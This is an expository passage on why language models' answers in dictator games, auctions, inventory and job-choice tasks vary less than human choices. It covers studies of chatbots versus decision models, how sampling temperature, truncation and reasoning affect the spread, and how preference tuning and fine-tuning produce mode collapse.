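The second task was an inventory decision known as the newsvendor problem. A seller orders newspapers before learning how many customers will come, with any number from 1 to 300 equally likely. The best order depends on the profit margin. If a paper costs $1 and sells for $4, the seller should order enough to meet demand three-quarters of the time, or about 225 copies. The models' orders clustered near the most profitable quantity, while people's orders varied from round to round and often missed it. The models' choices varied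 little in both tasks, but they were close to the best choice only in this one.

Feng and colleagues also showed GPT-4o the first 30 rounds of one person's auction record and asked it to continue the pattern for the remaining 30. They repeated this with the other human sellers' records, and GPT-4o's prices had a standard deviation of 21.9 and an entropy of 4.62 bits, almost as much variation as people showed. Many of the differences between sellers came from the human records. But GPT-4o can produce widely varying prices when prompted to, even though its default range is narrow.

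In Vitali and Banaji's *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the amount that chatbots gave changed sharply with the prompt. The researchers told Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that they could give up to $0.30 of imaginary money to a "Person X" who had made a statement about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. Depending on the condition, Person X had said either that the man was more likely to be a doctor or that the two were equally likely to be doctors.

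Claude transferred $0 in the first condition and $0.15 in the second, and Vitali and Banaji describe the separation between the two sets of transfers as maximal. GPT-4o transferred about the same in both, $0.14 and $0.15. Claude's figures are typical amounts, not measures of spread, so they only suggest that it gave a fixed amount in each condition.

The same study found clearer evidence of constant answers in a rating task. In all 840 sessions, Claude rated the statement about the man 1 out of 7 for both fairness and justness. The median human ratings were 3 or 4. A model can give the same answer to a question hundreds of times but a very different one when a detail of the situation changes, as with the gifts.

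### Decision models and the chatbots of 2026

The comparison that Saxena and colleagues published in November 2026 covers much newer chatbots. They tested eight, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Two of the eight also ran with different settings for how much they reason before answering, which makes ten versions in all. The games supplied seven roles, since the researchers left out the prisoner's dilemma. (One of the three researchers is affiliated with Google DeepMind, and Google paid for the use of its Gemini models.)

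Saxena and colleagues were mainly interested in decision models, new systems that assign a probability to each listed option instead of writing text. A decision model gives a whole distribution in a single step, while estimating a chatbot's distribution takes many answers. They tested ten decision models and treated the four that scored highest on a general decision-making benchmark as the leading group: Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and one from the search company Perplexity.

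#### Further from people than random choice

The chatbots won more typicality contests than the leading decision models did, and several won more than people do against each other. But the decision models were closer to the human distribution. The researchers ran each of the four in two answer formats and compared them with ten chatbot versions, for 80 comparisons in total. The decision model had a significantly smaller Wasserstein-1 distance from people in 79 of these, and the other showed no significant difference.

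A simpler baseline is a player who picks at random, with every option equally likely. In the ten-dictator group, a player who picked whole-dollar amounts this way would be about $16 away from the group, while a model that always gave $50 is $25 away. But the random player would win only 1% of typicality contests, compared with 60% for the constant model. The random player covers the whole range without favouring the amounts that people prefer, while the constant model always gives one of those preferred amounts and misses the rest of the range.

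Saxena and colleagues report how far each chatbot is from the leading decision models, and how far those models are from the random player. Combining the two distances gives each chatbot's position relative to random choice, averaged over the seven roles.

| Chatbot | Extra distance from people, compared with random choice (% of answer range) | Typicality win rate above that of random choice (percentage points) |
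|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning on | 8.1 | 33.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.2 | 27.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 12.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13.3 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 16.5 | 26.6 |

Every chatbot in the table was further from people than random choice was. GPT-6 Sol was further by 16.5 points, equivalent to $16.50 in a $100 game. That falls between the results for a model that always chooses $50 in two cases. In the ten-dictator example, that model is 9 points further away than the random player. If people instead chose every amount equally often, random choice would match them exactly and the model would be 25 points away.

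The win rates suggest that these distances arise because the chatbots' choices vary too little, rather than because they centre on the wrong amounts. The chatbots usually picked amounts that are common among people.

Sampling error doesn't explain the gap either. Each chatbot's distribution comes from 50 answers, while a decision model's is an average of stated probabilities, so the decision models have a small advantage. But 50 answers drawn from the ten-dictator distribution would differ from it by only about 4 points by chance, and even the smallest figure in the table is twice that.

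Saxena and colleagues measured distance on a different scale from Xie and colleagues, so the two sets of results can't be read as a trend from 2024 to 2026. The later paper reports only averages over the seven roles, so it can't show whether the dictator game is still the one in which chatbots vary least.

The link between a model's size and how closely its choices match people's is also weaker than it looked in 2024. GPT-6 Luna was closer to people than GPT-6 Sol, which costs twenty times as much to use, but Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash was slightly further away than Gemini 4 Argon. The small Qwen model went from the closest to one of the furthest when the researchers turned its reasoning off.

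The decision models' choices were less narrow than the chatbots', but much of their closeness to people came simply from spreading probability widely. Random choice already comes fairly close to people in these games because people's choices are sometimes spread almost evenly. The best result, from Perplexity's model, was only 2.4 points closer to people than random choice was, and Jev was further away than random choice in both answer formats. The decision models' win rates were also only 4 to 9 points above the random player's.

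#### Spending plans and job offers

The chatbots' answers also varied little in a survey of household spending, which had no equal split to choose. The survey asked what people would do if their income were 10% higher or 10% lower, and offered seven answers to each question, such as saving some of the extra money and spending the rest. Saxena and colleagues gave the models the characteristics of 1,000 real American households, including age, education and income, and collected one answer for each.

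Despite those 1,000 different descriptions, seven of the nine chatbot versions in this test were further from the human answers than random choice was, with KL divergences of 1.22 to 2.47 bits, compared with 0.66 for random choice. The other two, Gemini 4 Argon and GLM-5.3 Flash, matched the most common human answers and the spread around them fairly well, though the leading decision models still did better. Gemini 4 Argon had been 14.7 points worse than random choice in the games, so a model can be narrow in one kind of task and not in another.

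The job-offer task used data from a 2017 field experiment by the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais. Applicants for call-centre jobs chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home, at various wages. Saxena and colleagues gave the models 29 different wage gaps for each of five arrangements. They repeated every choice six times at each of two wage levels and in both orders, for a total of 696 answers per model for each arrangement.

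As the wage gap grew, the share of people who chose the better-paid job rose gradually, whereas the chatbots' share rose in a step. This is largely because people differ in how much they value flexibility. Suppose working from home is worth $1 an hour to one applicant and $4 to another. When the office job pays $2 an hour more, the first takes it and the second works from home. Each switches once, but at a different wage gap, so the share rises smoothly across a large group. A chatbot that always puts the same value on working from home switches at a single wage gap, as one consistent person would.

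An estimated 25–30% of the applicants weren't paying attention and chose at random. The researchers removed that effect before comparing the curves, so the applicants' original choices varied even more than the published curves suggest. The estimated rate of random choice was below 10% for every chatbot and close to zero for most.

GPT-6 Sol came closest to people among the chatbots in this task, with an average gap of about $1.55 an hour between its curve and the human one. GPT-6 Luna was the furthest away, at about $2.15. In the games, however, Luna was among the closest to people and Sol was the furthest of the chatbots in the table, so neither can be called the narrower model in general.

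Two of the underlying models appear in the study as both a chatbot and a decision model. In the spending survey, GPT-6 Luna was about 1.6 bits from people when it wrote its answers as a chatbot, much worse than random choice. The decision model that OpenAI offers under the same name matched people about as well as the leading group. In the job task, the Qwen chatbot was about $2.10 from the human curve, while AnyJev, a decision model that runs on the same Qwen model, was $1.46 away and generally produced a smooth curve. Extra training for decision-making could explain part of the difference. But both pairs suggest that the narrowness depends partly on how a system turns its probabilities into an answer, not only on the underlying model.

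## Sampling temperature and other settings that control randomness

Repeated sessions with one chatbot differ mainly because the software draws each token at random. Researchers can change the rules for that draw without retraining the model, so those rules are the easiest explanation to test for why a chatbot's choices vary so little.

### What temperature does

If a model gives option *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, sampling at temperature *T* uses

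*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) ÷ the sum of *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*) over all options *j*.

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures sharpen them and higher ones flatten them.

Suppose a model dividing $100 gives $50 with probability 0.97, $0 with probability 0.015, $25 with probability 0.01 and $100 with probability 0.005. At temperature 2 the exponent is one half, so we take the square root of each probability: 0.985, 0.122, 0.100 and 0.071. Dividing these by their sum, 1.278, gives new probabilities of about 0.77, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06. The table compares the model at several temperatures with the group of ten dictators.

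| Temperature | $50 | $0 | $25 | $100 | Standard deviation | Wasserstein-1 distance from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0 | $25 |
| 1 | 97.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | $7 | $24 |
| 2 | 77.1% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 5.5% | $20 | $15 |
| 8 | 37.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% | 19.3% | $34 | $8 |
| No upper limit | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | $37 | $9 |
| Ten dictators | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | $30 | $0 |

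No temperature brings the share of zero gifts up to the group's 30%. The share rises with temperature, but only towards 25%, because all four options approach equal probability. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order, and as $50 becomes less likely, every other option becomes more likely. At a temperature of about 14.5, the model gives $50 and $0 in the same 4-to-3 ratio as the group, but it also gives away the full $100 in 22% of sessions, compared with 10% of the group. A model that wrongly ranked $25 above $0 would still do so at every temperature.

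A model's choices can have about the same standard deviation as people's but a different distribution. At temperature 2, the standard deviation of the model's gifts is $20, close to the $21.7 for people playing the dictator game on MobLab, but only about one in ten of the model's gifts is zero, compared with about one in three on MobLab.

### Temperature 0 and truncation

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Even a model whose probabilities matched the ten dictators exactly would then give $50 every time, because $50 has a probability of 40% and no other amount has more than 30%. The lack of variation would come from the setting, and the answers would not show how the model distributed the other 60% of its probability. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that few of the simulation studies it reviewed mentioned temperature, so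 readers of the others cannot rule this out.

But temperature 0 can't explain the main dictator results. GPT-4 gave $50 in every usable session at a temperature of 1. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) also used a temperature of 1 to run dictator games with eight models from different companies. They asked for a split in ten wordings and repeated each wording ten times. Most models centred on an equal split. DeepSeek's V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku hardly departed from it, even when the researchers changed the amount or the currency.

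Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more erratic, partly because small differences in wording sharply changed the share it kept. For example, it was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Pooling answers to different wordings can make a model's choices look more varied than they are for any single wording.

Truncation also narrows choices, by deleting unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold *p*. Min-p sampling keeps tokens whose probability exceeds a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability.

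These rules are meant to stop a model from occasionally writing nonsense, but they filter tokens by probability alone, so they can also remove sensible minority answers. In the example at temperature 1, $50 has a probability of 0.97, so a top-p of 0.95 removes every other amount. A min-p of 0.05 does the same, because it removes any token with a probability below 0.0485 (5% of 0.97). With either setting, a model that would otherwise give another amount in 3% of sessions would always give $50.

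### Four million answers to management problems

The largest test of these settings comes from operations management, the study of decisions about stock, prices and supply. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave language models nine experiments that other researchers had run with people, including the reserve-price auction and the newsvendor problem. In a detailed analysis of Llama 3.3 70B, a mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein-1 distance between its responses and people's in four of the nine experiments.

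They then varied the sampling settings of Qwen2.5 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0. At each temperature, they ran the model without truncation and with five levels each of top-p, min-p and top-k, for 16 settings per temperature and 144 in all. Running every experiment under every setting took more than four million interactions.

The best settings reduced the model's distance from people by between 12% and 76%, depending on the experiment. For the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, the reduction was between 4% and 51%. The table gives the larger model's distance for six decisions, each with the truncation rule that worked best at that temperature.

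| Decision | Temperature 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve price with one bidder | 8.0 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Reserve price with ten bidders | 23.6 | 22.5 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| Newsvendor order, low-profit product | 29.7 | 22.8 | 22.1 | 20.8 |
| Newsvendor order, high-profit product | 45.3 | 45.5 | 32.0 | 37.9 |
| Bid in an auction where winners pay their own bid | 17.0 | 17.0 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
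| Supplier's production capacity | 35.6 | 36.4 | 49.7 | 55.6 |

Most of the improvement came at temperatures of 3 or more. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 closed 23% of the gap for one newsvendor order, 8% or less for both reserve prices, and none of it for the other three decisions. In the capacity decision, more randomness moved the model's choices further from people's.

Models also give fewer valid answers at high temperatures. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as complete only if the model returned valid numbers for every condition of an experiment, and the completion rate often fell sharply above a temperature of 1.5. They let the model try each question up to three times and excluded runs that still failed, so the distances at high temperatures describe only the completed runs.

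The formula explains the failures. A model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, most of which would make no sense as a gift. Suppose those tokens have a combined probability of 0.01% at temperature 1, or about one in a billion each. Their combined probability rises to about 8% at temperature 1.5 and 71% at temperature 2. Truncation can remove these tokens, but a strict rule also removes valid gifts that the model rarely chooses.

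Some broken answers are still valid numbers. When Llama 3.3 70B set reserve prices with seven bidders at a temperature of 1.5, the distance between its prices and people's was about 6 × 10²⁰, even though people's prices run from 0 to 100. A few extremely long numbers are enough to produce a distance that large.

Even the successful results probably overstate what temperature can do. Zhang and colleagues chose the best settings by comparing the output with the human data, and the best setting differed from task to task, so a researcher without human data wouldn't know which to use. Raising the temperature also makes a model's choices more random, and random choice was already closer to people's choices than any chatbot in the table of 2026 results. A shorter distance from the human data may therefore mean only that the model has become more random.

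### When a model reasons before it answers

Many recent chatbots write a long passage of reasoning before they give an answer. The software draws every token of that passage at random too, so most of the randomness can move from the answer into the reasoning. The probability of an amount is then

P(amount) = the sum, over all possible passages of reasoning, of P(passage) × P(amount given that passage).

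Suppose 60% of a model's passages conclude that an equal split is fair and 40% conclude that the dictator may keep everything. After either conclusion, the model writes the matching amount with a probability of 0.999. The final token's entropy is then about 0.01 bits, which makes the model look nearly deterministic. But over many sessions its gifts would split roughly 60 to 40 between $50 and $0, with an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the final token's probability no longer measures how much the gifts vary.

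If nearly every passage a chatbot writes ends by arguing for an equal split, raising the temperature varies the wording much more than the conclusion.

#### Qwen with and without reasoning

In a comparison based on five of the six games, Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B was closer to people with its reasoning on, by about 9% of the answer range. But they used the developer's recommended settings, which differ between the two modes. The temperature was 1.0 and top-p was 0.95 with reasoning on, compared with 0.7 and 0.8 with it off.

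That difference alone could matter a great deal. Suppose the model has a 73% chance of choosing one option and a 27% chance of choosing another. A temperature of 0.7 raises the 73% to just over 80%. Software usually applies top-p after temperature, and a top-p of 0.8 would then leave only the first option, so the model would choose it every time. Under the settings for reasoning, the same model would still choose the second option 27% of the time.

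Reasoning also seems to have changed which amounts the model chose most often. Its typicality win rate was 19 percentage points higher with reasoning on, so it more often chose amounts common among people. Some of the 9 points could therefore come from its answers being centred closer to people's, rather than from a change in spread.

A second comparison from the same study is less confounded, because only the amount of reasoning changed. In the games, Gemini 3.8 Flash was about 2 points closer to people at its default level of reasoning than at the low level. In the household spending survey, it was 0.05 bits closer at the low level. Neither result suggests that more reasoning improves the match with people much.

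#### The same model under the same settings

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran a cleaner test, though it used only two-way choices and didn't include the dictator game. He tested three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) with reasoning on and off, at a temperature of 1 and with top-p and top-k truncation disabled. In one task, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. With a stated probability of two-thirds, a model that followed the instruction would choose the less likely letter in about a third of sessions.

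Reasoning made the choices less varied. When the two stated probabilities were unequal, Gemma and Qwen with reasoning each picked the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies. Nemotron picked the less likely letter 46 times with reasoning and 1,450 times without. Reasoning also raised Qwen's average error, the gap between a letter's stated probability and how often Qwen chose it, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

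Raising the temperature didn't bring any of the three models to the stated probabilities. Without reasoning, Gemma picked the more likely letter in all 23,040 of its answers across six temperatures up to 1.5. Qwen's answers became less extreme at higher temperatures but still didn't match the stated probabilities. In a separate game where each player tries to outguess the other, higher temperatures pushed choices towards an even split, as the formula predicts, even when the best strategy was uneven.

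The written reasoning helps explain the narrow choices in that game. Foster read a sample of replies, and in all 16 from Gemma, the model worked out the correct mix of the two actions, then gave reasons for playing just one. In one reply, it wrote that in theory it should flip a coin, then continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose.

In the version of the game where both actions were equally good, Gemma with reasoning picked the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had reversed the order of the actions in half the prompts, so the pooled results split exactly 50–50 even though the model never varied its answer to any given prompt.

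Asking an ordinary chatbot to explain itself before choosing has a weaker effect. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, the average choice shifted, but the spread seldom moved closer to the human one. In one inventory task, the average order rose from 7.9 to 9.5 units under one payment scheme and from 9.2 to 10.0 under another. They also had a second model score the explanations, and those that justified repeating the same action because the situation was uncertain tended to go with a worse match to the human spread.

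Models can vary their choices when a tool supplies the randomness. Foster gave six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, a tool that returns a random number. Their average errors in matching the probabilities stated in the prompt fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce. But the tool helps only if the model uses it. Gemma used it every time the prompt stated the probabilities, and in only 7% of its decisions in the larger-prize versions of the outguessing game. In the dictator game, the model has to name one amount, and the prompt gives it no reason to randomize.

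### Reading the probabilities directly

For a model that answers immediately, researchers can read each option's probability from the software instead of sampling answers. This avoids sampling error, so they can tell a probability of 0.97 from one of 0.999, which they couldn't do from thirty identical answers. Temperature and truncation don't affect the result either, because researchers read the probabilities before the software applies those settings.

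Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities of a model's possible answers. Where they do, a model may write the same gift as "50", "$50" or "half", so a researcher has to add up the probabilities of the alternatives. If the model writes a preamble or reasons before answering, the probabilities apply only after that particular text, and the researcher has to sample whole replies instead.

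Sampling settings may also explain part of the difference in the job-offer task between the Qwen chatbot and AnyJev, the decision model that runs on the same Qwen model. AnyJev returns its probabilities directly, but Saxena and colleagues ran the chatbot without reasoning, at the settings that make a model always choose an option to which it gives a 73% probability.

Reading the probabilities directly doesn't settle what they mean. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* acknowledges that they can show how unsure a model is about its response and that they don't directly represent differences among people. A probability of 0.3 on giving nothing isn't necessarily a prediction that 30% of people will give nothing. The paper still recommends testing several temperatures.

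### How much of the narrowness the settings explain

How to interpret low variation depends on the settings a study used. At temperature 0, the lack of variation between identical sessions comes entirely from the setting. At temperature 1 without truncation, answers follow the model's own probabilities, so answers that vary little mean those probabilities are concentrated. Foster ran three open models at these settings, and they were still almost deterministic when they reasoned.

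The commercial chatbots of 2026 are harder to judge because their providers don't disclose all the sampling settings, and some don't let users choose a temperature. Hidden truncation could therefore partly explain why their choices vary so little, especially where a model gives a second answer only occasionally.

For models that answer without reasoning, the management experiments suggest that raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, which is still a usable setting, closes at most about a quarter of the gap between the models and people, and sometimes none of it. No one has published the same test for the dictator game. But a higher temperature can't make gifts of zero more common without making every other rare gift more common too, so it is unlikely to close the rest of the gap. Most of the narrowness at ordinary settings must already be in the probabilities that training produced.

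## Preference tuning and the loss of variety

Two main steps turn a base model into a chat-tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example responses, and preference tuning trains it on judgments of which answers are better. Either step could narrow the model's choices. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for a tuned model putting nearly all its probability on one or a few outputs.

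The evidence is mixed on which stage of training reduces variety, and most of it comes from factual questions, stories and metaphors rather than economic games. People usually attribute the loss to preference tuning, and the mathematics shows that a mild preference for equal splits among raters could make a model give $50 almost every time.

### How a small preference becomes a near-constant answer

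RLHF trains the language model to raise the score that its answers get from a reward model, a program that learns from raters' rankings. Pursuing the score alone could push the model into incoherent text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before this stage. They try to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

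where π(*y*) is the tuned model's probability of answer *y*, π₀(*y*) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the divergence defined earlier, here weighted by the tuned model's probabilities and measured with natural logarithms.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to this problem:

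π*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(R(*y*)/β) ÷ *Z*,

where R(*y*) is the reward and *Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) exp(R(*y*)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best distribution, we can rewrite the objective as β ln *Z* − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley described this solution in 2022 as a form of Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, but it derives from the same objective.

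Suppose the reference model's gifts have the same distribution as the ten dictators' gifts, and an equal split earns one more unit of reward than any other gift. At β = 1, the weight on $50 is 0.4 × *e*, or 1.09, while the other gifts keep a combined weight of 0.6. The share of $50 gifts rises from 40% to 1.09/1.69, or 64%. At β = 0.25, the 0.4 is multiplied by *e*⁴, about 55, and the share rises to 97%.

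| Penalty strength β | $50 | $0 | $25 | $100 | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | $30 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 64.4% | 17.8% | 11.9% | 5.9% | $24 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 83.1% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 2.8% | $17 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 97.3% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.4% | $7 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.003% | 0.002% | 0.001% | $0.40 | 0.001 |

Under the formula developers commonly use to turn rankings into scores, one unit of reward means raters would pick the equal split over another gift about 73% of the time. At β = 0.25, this preference produces a model that splits equally 97 times in 100. Thirty sessions with that model would all end in $50 about 44% of the time, so GPT-4's thirty identical gifts are compatible with quite a mild preference.

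The penalty restrains the model when β is large. At β = 1, a model that always gave $50 would get the full unit of reward but lose 0.92 to the penalty, for a score of 0.08, while the untouched reference model scores 0.40. At β = 0.25, a model that always gave $50 would lose only 0.23 and score 0.77, close to the maximum of 0.78.

Developers often use much weaker penalties than these. GX-Chen and colleagues call β = 0.001 common. At that strength, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward lead of 0.1 units makes one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In the dictator example, a lead of 0.01 units would raise the share of equal splits to 99.99%. These β values are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, which differs between developers.

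Reward can also change which amount is most common, which temperature can't do. If the extra unit of reward went to $25 instead of $50, the model would give $25 more often than $50 at any β below 1.44. At β = 0.25 it would give $25 in 93% of sessions, although only two of the ten dictators gave that amount. Companies that reward different things could therefore produce models that each concentrate on one choice, with that choice differing between models, as happened with the chatbots of 2024 in the bomb risk game.

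### When several answers earn the same reward

The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper suggests that the objective always leads to collapse. Whether it does depends on the rewards. For any two answers *a* and *b*, the solution gives

π*(*a*)/π*(*b*) = π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*) × exp((R(*a*) − R(*b*))/β).

If two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their ratio does not change. A model that started with the ten dictators' proportions would keep them at every β if raters liked all gifts equally. If raters liked $50 and $0 equally and disliked the rest, training with a weak penalty would remove $25 and $100 but leave $50 and $0 at 57% and 43%. The standard deviation of that model's gifts would be about $25, more than the $21.7 among human dictators on MobLab.

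GX-Chen and colleagues prove this result themselves. They still count equal rewards as a cause of collapse because they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that standard, a reference model that gives $50 in 99% of sessions and $0 in 1% stays collapsed after training, since the objective never raises the probability of a rare answer relative to that of an equally rewarded common one. But training in that case only fails to add variety and doesn't remove any. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the more careful claim that common settings "tend to" concentrate probability on a single high-reward region.

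#### Training that misses its target

Models can lose variety even when the rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random whole number, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned nothing. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths and random starting points. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured at the start.

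The formula can't fully explain the collapse. It predicts the same ratio of 1s to 2s in every run, because that ratio depends only on the starting model. If most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the others settled on 2, and the two outcomes can't both be the solution to the same problem. At least some of the collapse must have come from the training process.

Chance is a likely mechanism. Training uses small samples of the model's own answers, so a number that happens to come up more often gets more reinforcement and then comes up even more often. The penalty should counteract this, but it is very weak at these settings. In the dictator example with equal rewards and β = 0.001, a model that collapsed onto $50 would lose only 0.0009 units compared with one that kept the original spread. Noise in training could easily hide a difference that small.

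*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related argument that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL penalty only opposes it. Without a penalty, even a tiny lead in reward for one answer makes it optimal to give that answer every time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because the solution leaves every answer with some probability. Both claims are true. At β = 0.1 in the dictator example, the other three gifts remain possible, but together they appear about once in 15,000 sessions.

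Other training runs fit the formula better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training its own model, tracked alignment-related behaviours through reinforcement learning. A behaviour became more common if it received more reward than the model's other answers to the same prompt, and less common if it received less. If the reward was about the same, the behaviour stayed at the frequency it had after supervised fine-tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues trained their model on a single task, and the chance effects they saw may average out when training covers many different prompts.

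GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat requests with a learned reward model, and its answers lost only a little variety. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after, depending on the algorithm, with a standard error of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell by about an eighth, and a measure of variety in wording rose.

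#### Changing the penalty or the reward

One proposed remedy is to reverse the KL penalty, so that it penalizes the tuned model for giving too little probability to answers that the reference model gives. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the formula but doesn't guarantee variety. In the dictator example, the reversed penalty gives $50 a share of 63% at β = 1 and 87% at β = 0.25, compared with 64% and 97% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, the share is above 99%.

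Their remedy is to add a bonus to the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, just large enough to make all the good answers equally likely in the solution. With this change, many runs of the number task ended with nearly equal shares of 1s and 2s. Equal shares would be the wrong target for imitating people, since the ten dictators don't give all amounts equally often. A model that already had the human proportions would need equal rewards to keep them.

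### Narrowing without a reward model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no reward, though it can narrow a model in other ways. It trains the model to give high probability to the example responses. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) points out that this heavily penalizes the model for dropping any kind of answer in the examples. If ten demonstrators answered as the ten dictators did, SFT would train the model toward the same 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

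The SFT examples may not vary much, because demonstrators write what they think a chatbot should answer, which can differ from what they would do with their own $100. If nine in ten of them wrote an equal split, SFT would train the model to choose an equal split 90% of the time. The examples probably include few dictator games, so how much the model gives would depend on how it generalizes from other advice about sharing.

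Developers can also use raters' preferences to choose which examples to keep for supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a developer samples gifts from the ten-dictator model, and raters approve 80% of the equal splits and 20% of the other gifts. Training on the approved gifts raises the share of $50 gifts from 40% to 73%. Two more rounds raise it to 91% and then 98%, all without reinforcement learning.

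Raters may also favour answers because they are typical. We can represent this by adding α ln π₀(*y*) to the reward, so that common answers score higher even when they are no better. The solution then raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. With α four times β, the ten-dictator model would give $50 in 79% of sessions, $0 in 19% and $25 in 2%. Sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.2 would have the same effect. This mechanism always favours whatever was most common before, so it could produce constant equal splits even if raters had no view about fairness. However, this assumes that raters judge answers in economic games this way.

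### Which training stage narrows the answers

Researchers have attributed a loss of variety to the wrong training stage before. In November 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The model repeatedly gave nearly the same answers to questions that the base model answered in many ways, and Janus attributed this to RLHF. According to a later correction to the post, OpenAI had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, using human-written examples and model outputs that raters had scored highly.

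The post popularized the term "mode collapse" for chatbots, but we can't use it to determine what RLHF does. In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues directly compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF and found that RLHF produced less varied outputs. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models involved.

#### Factual questions

In *The Alignment Tax*, independent researcher Liu (2026) collected ten answers, at a temperature of 1, to each of the first 200 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu grouped the answers into clusters by how many pairs of neighbouring characters they shared. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 clusters per question, and the chat-tuned version averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 1.0% of questions before tuning and 28.5% after.

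That is a large loss of variety, but some of it may be desirable. A model that can answer a factual question correctly should give the same answer every time. This reason doesn't apply to the dictator game, where no gift is correct in that sense.

The effect also varied between models. The share of questions with a single cluster was only 5.5% for the tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for a tuned Mistral 7B. To find the cause, Liu compared successive versions of Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. The share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse and that supervised fine-tuning largely preserves variety.

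Out of 200 questions, however, those percentages amount to 0, 3 and 8. Liu reports that the differences between stages are statistically significant, but the same comparison for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave 0, 0 and 1. Liu also reports that a stricter standard for calling two answers similar raised the share of questions with a single cluster, when it should have separated more answers and lowered that share. The contrast between 1.0% and 28.5% for Qwen is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the evidence that DPO in particular reduces variety is weak.

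#### Open-ended requests

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a different conclusion. They gave 100 open-ended requests to successive versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, another family of models from the same institute, in two sizes each. They collected 50 answers per request and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers to most requests were already near-paraphrases of one another. DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning made them only slightly more alike.

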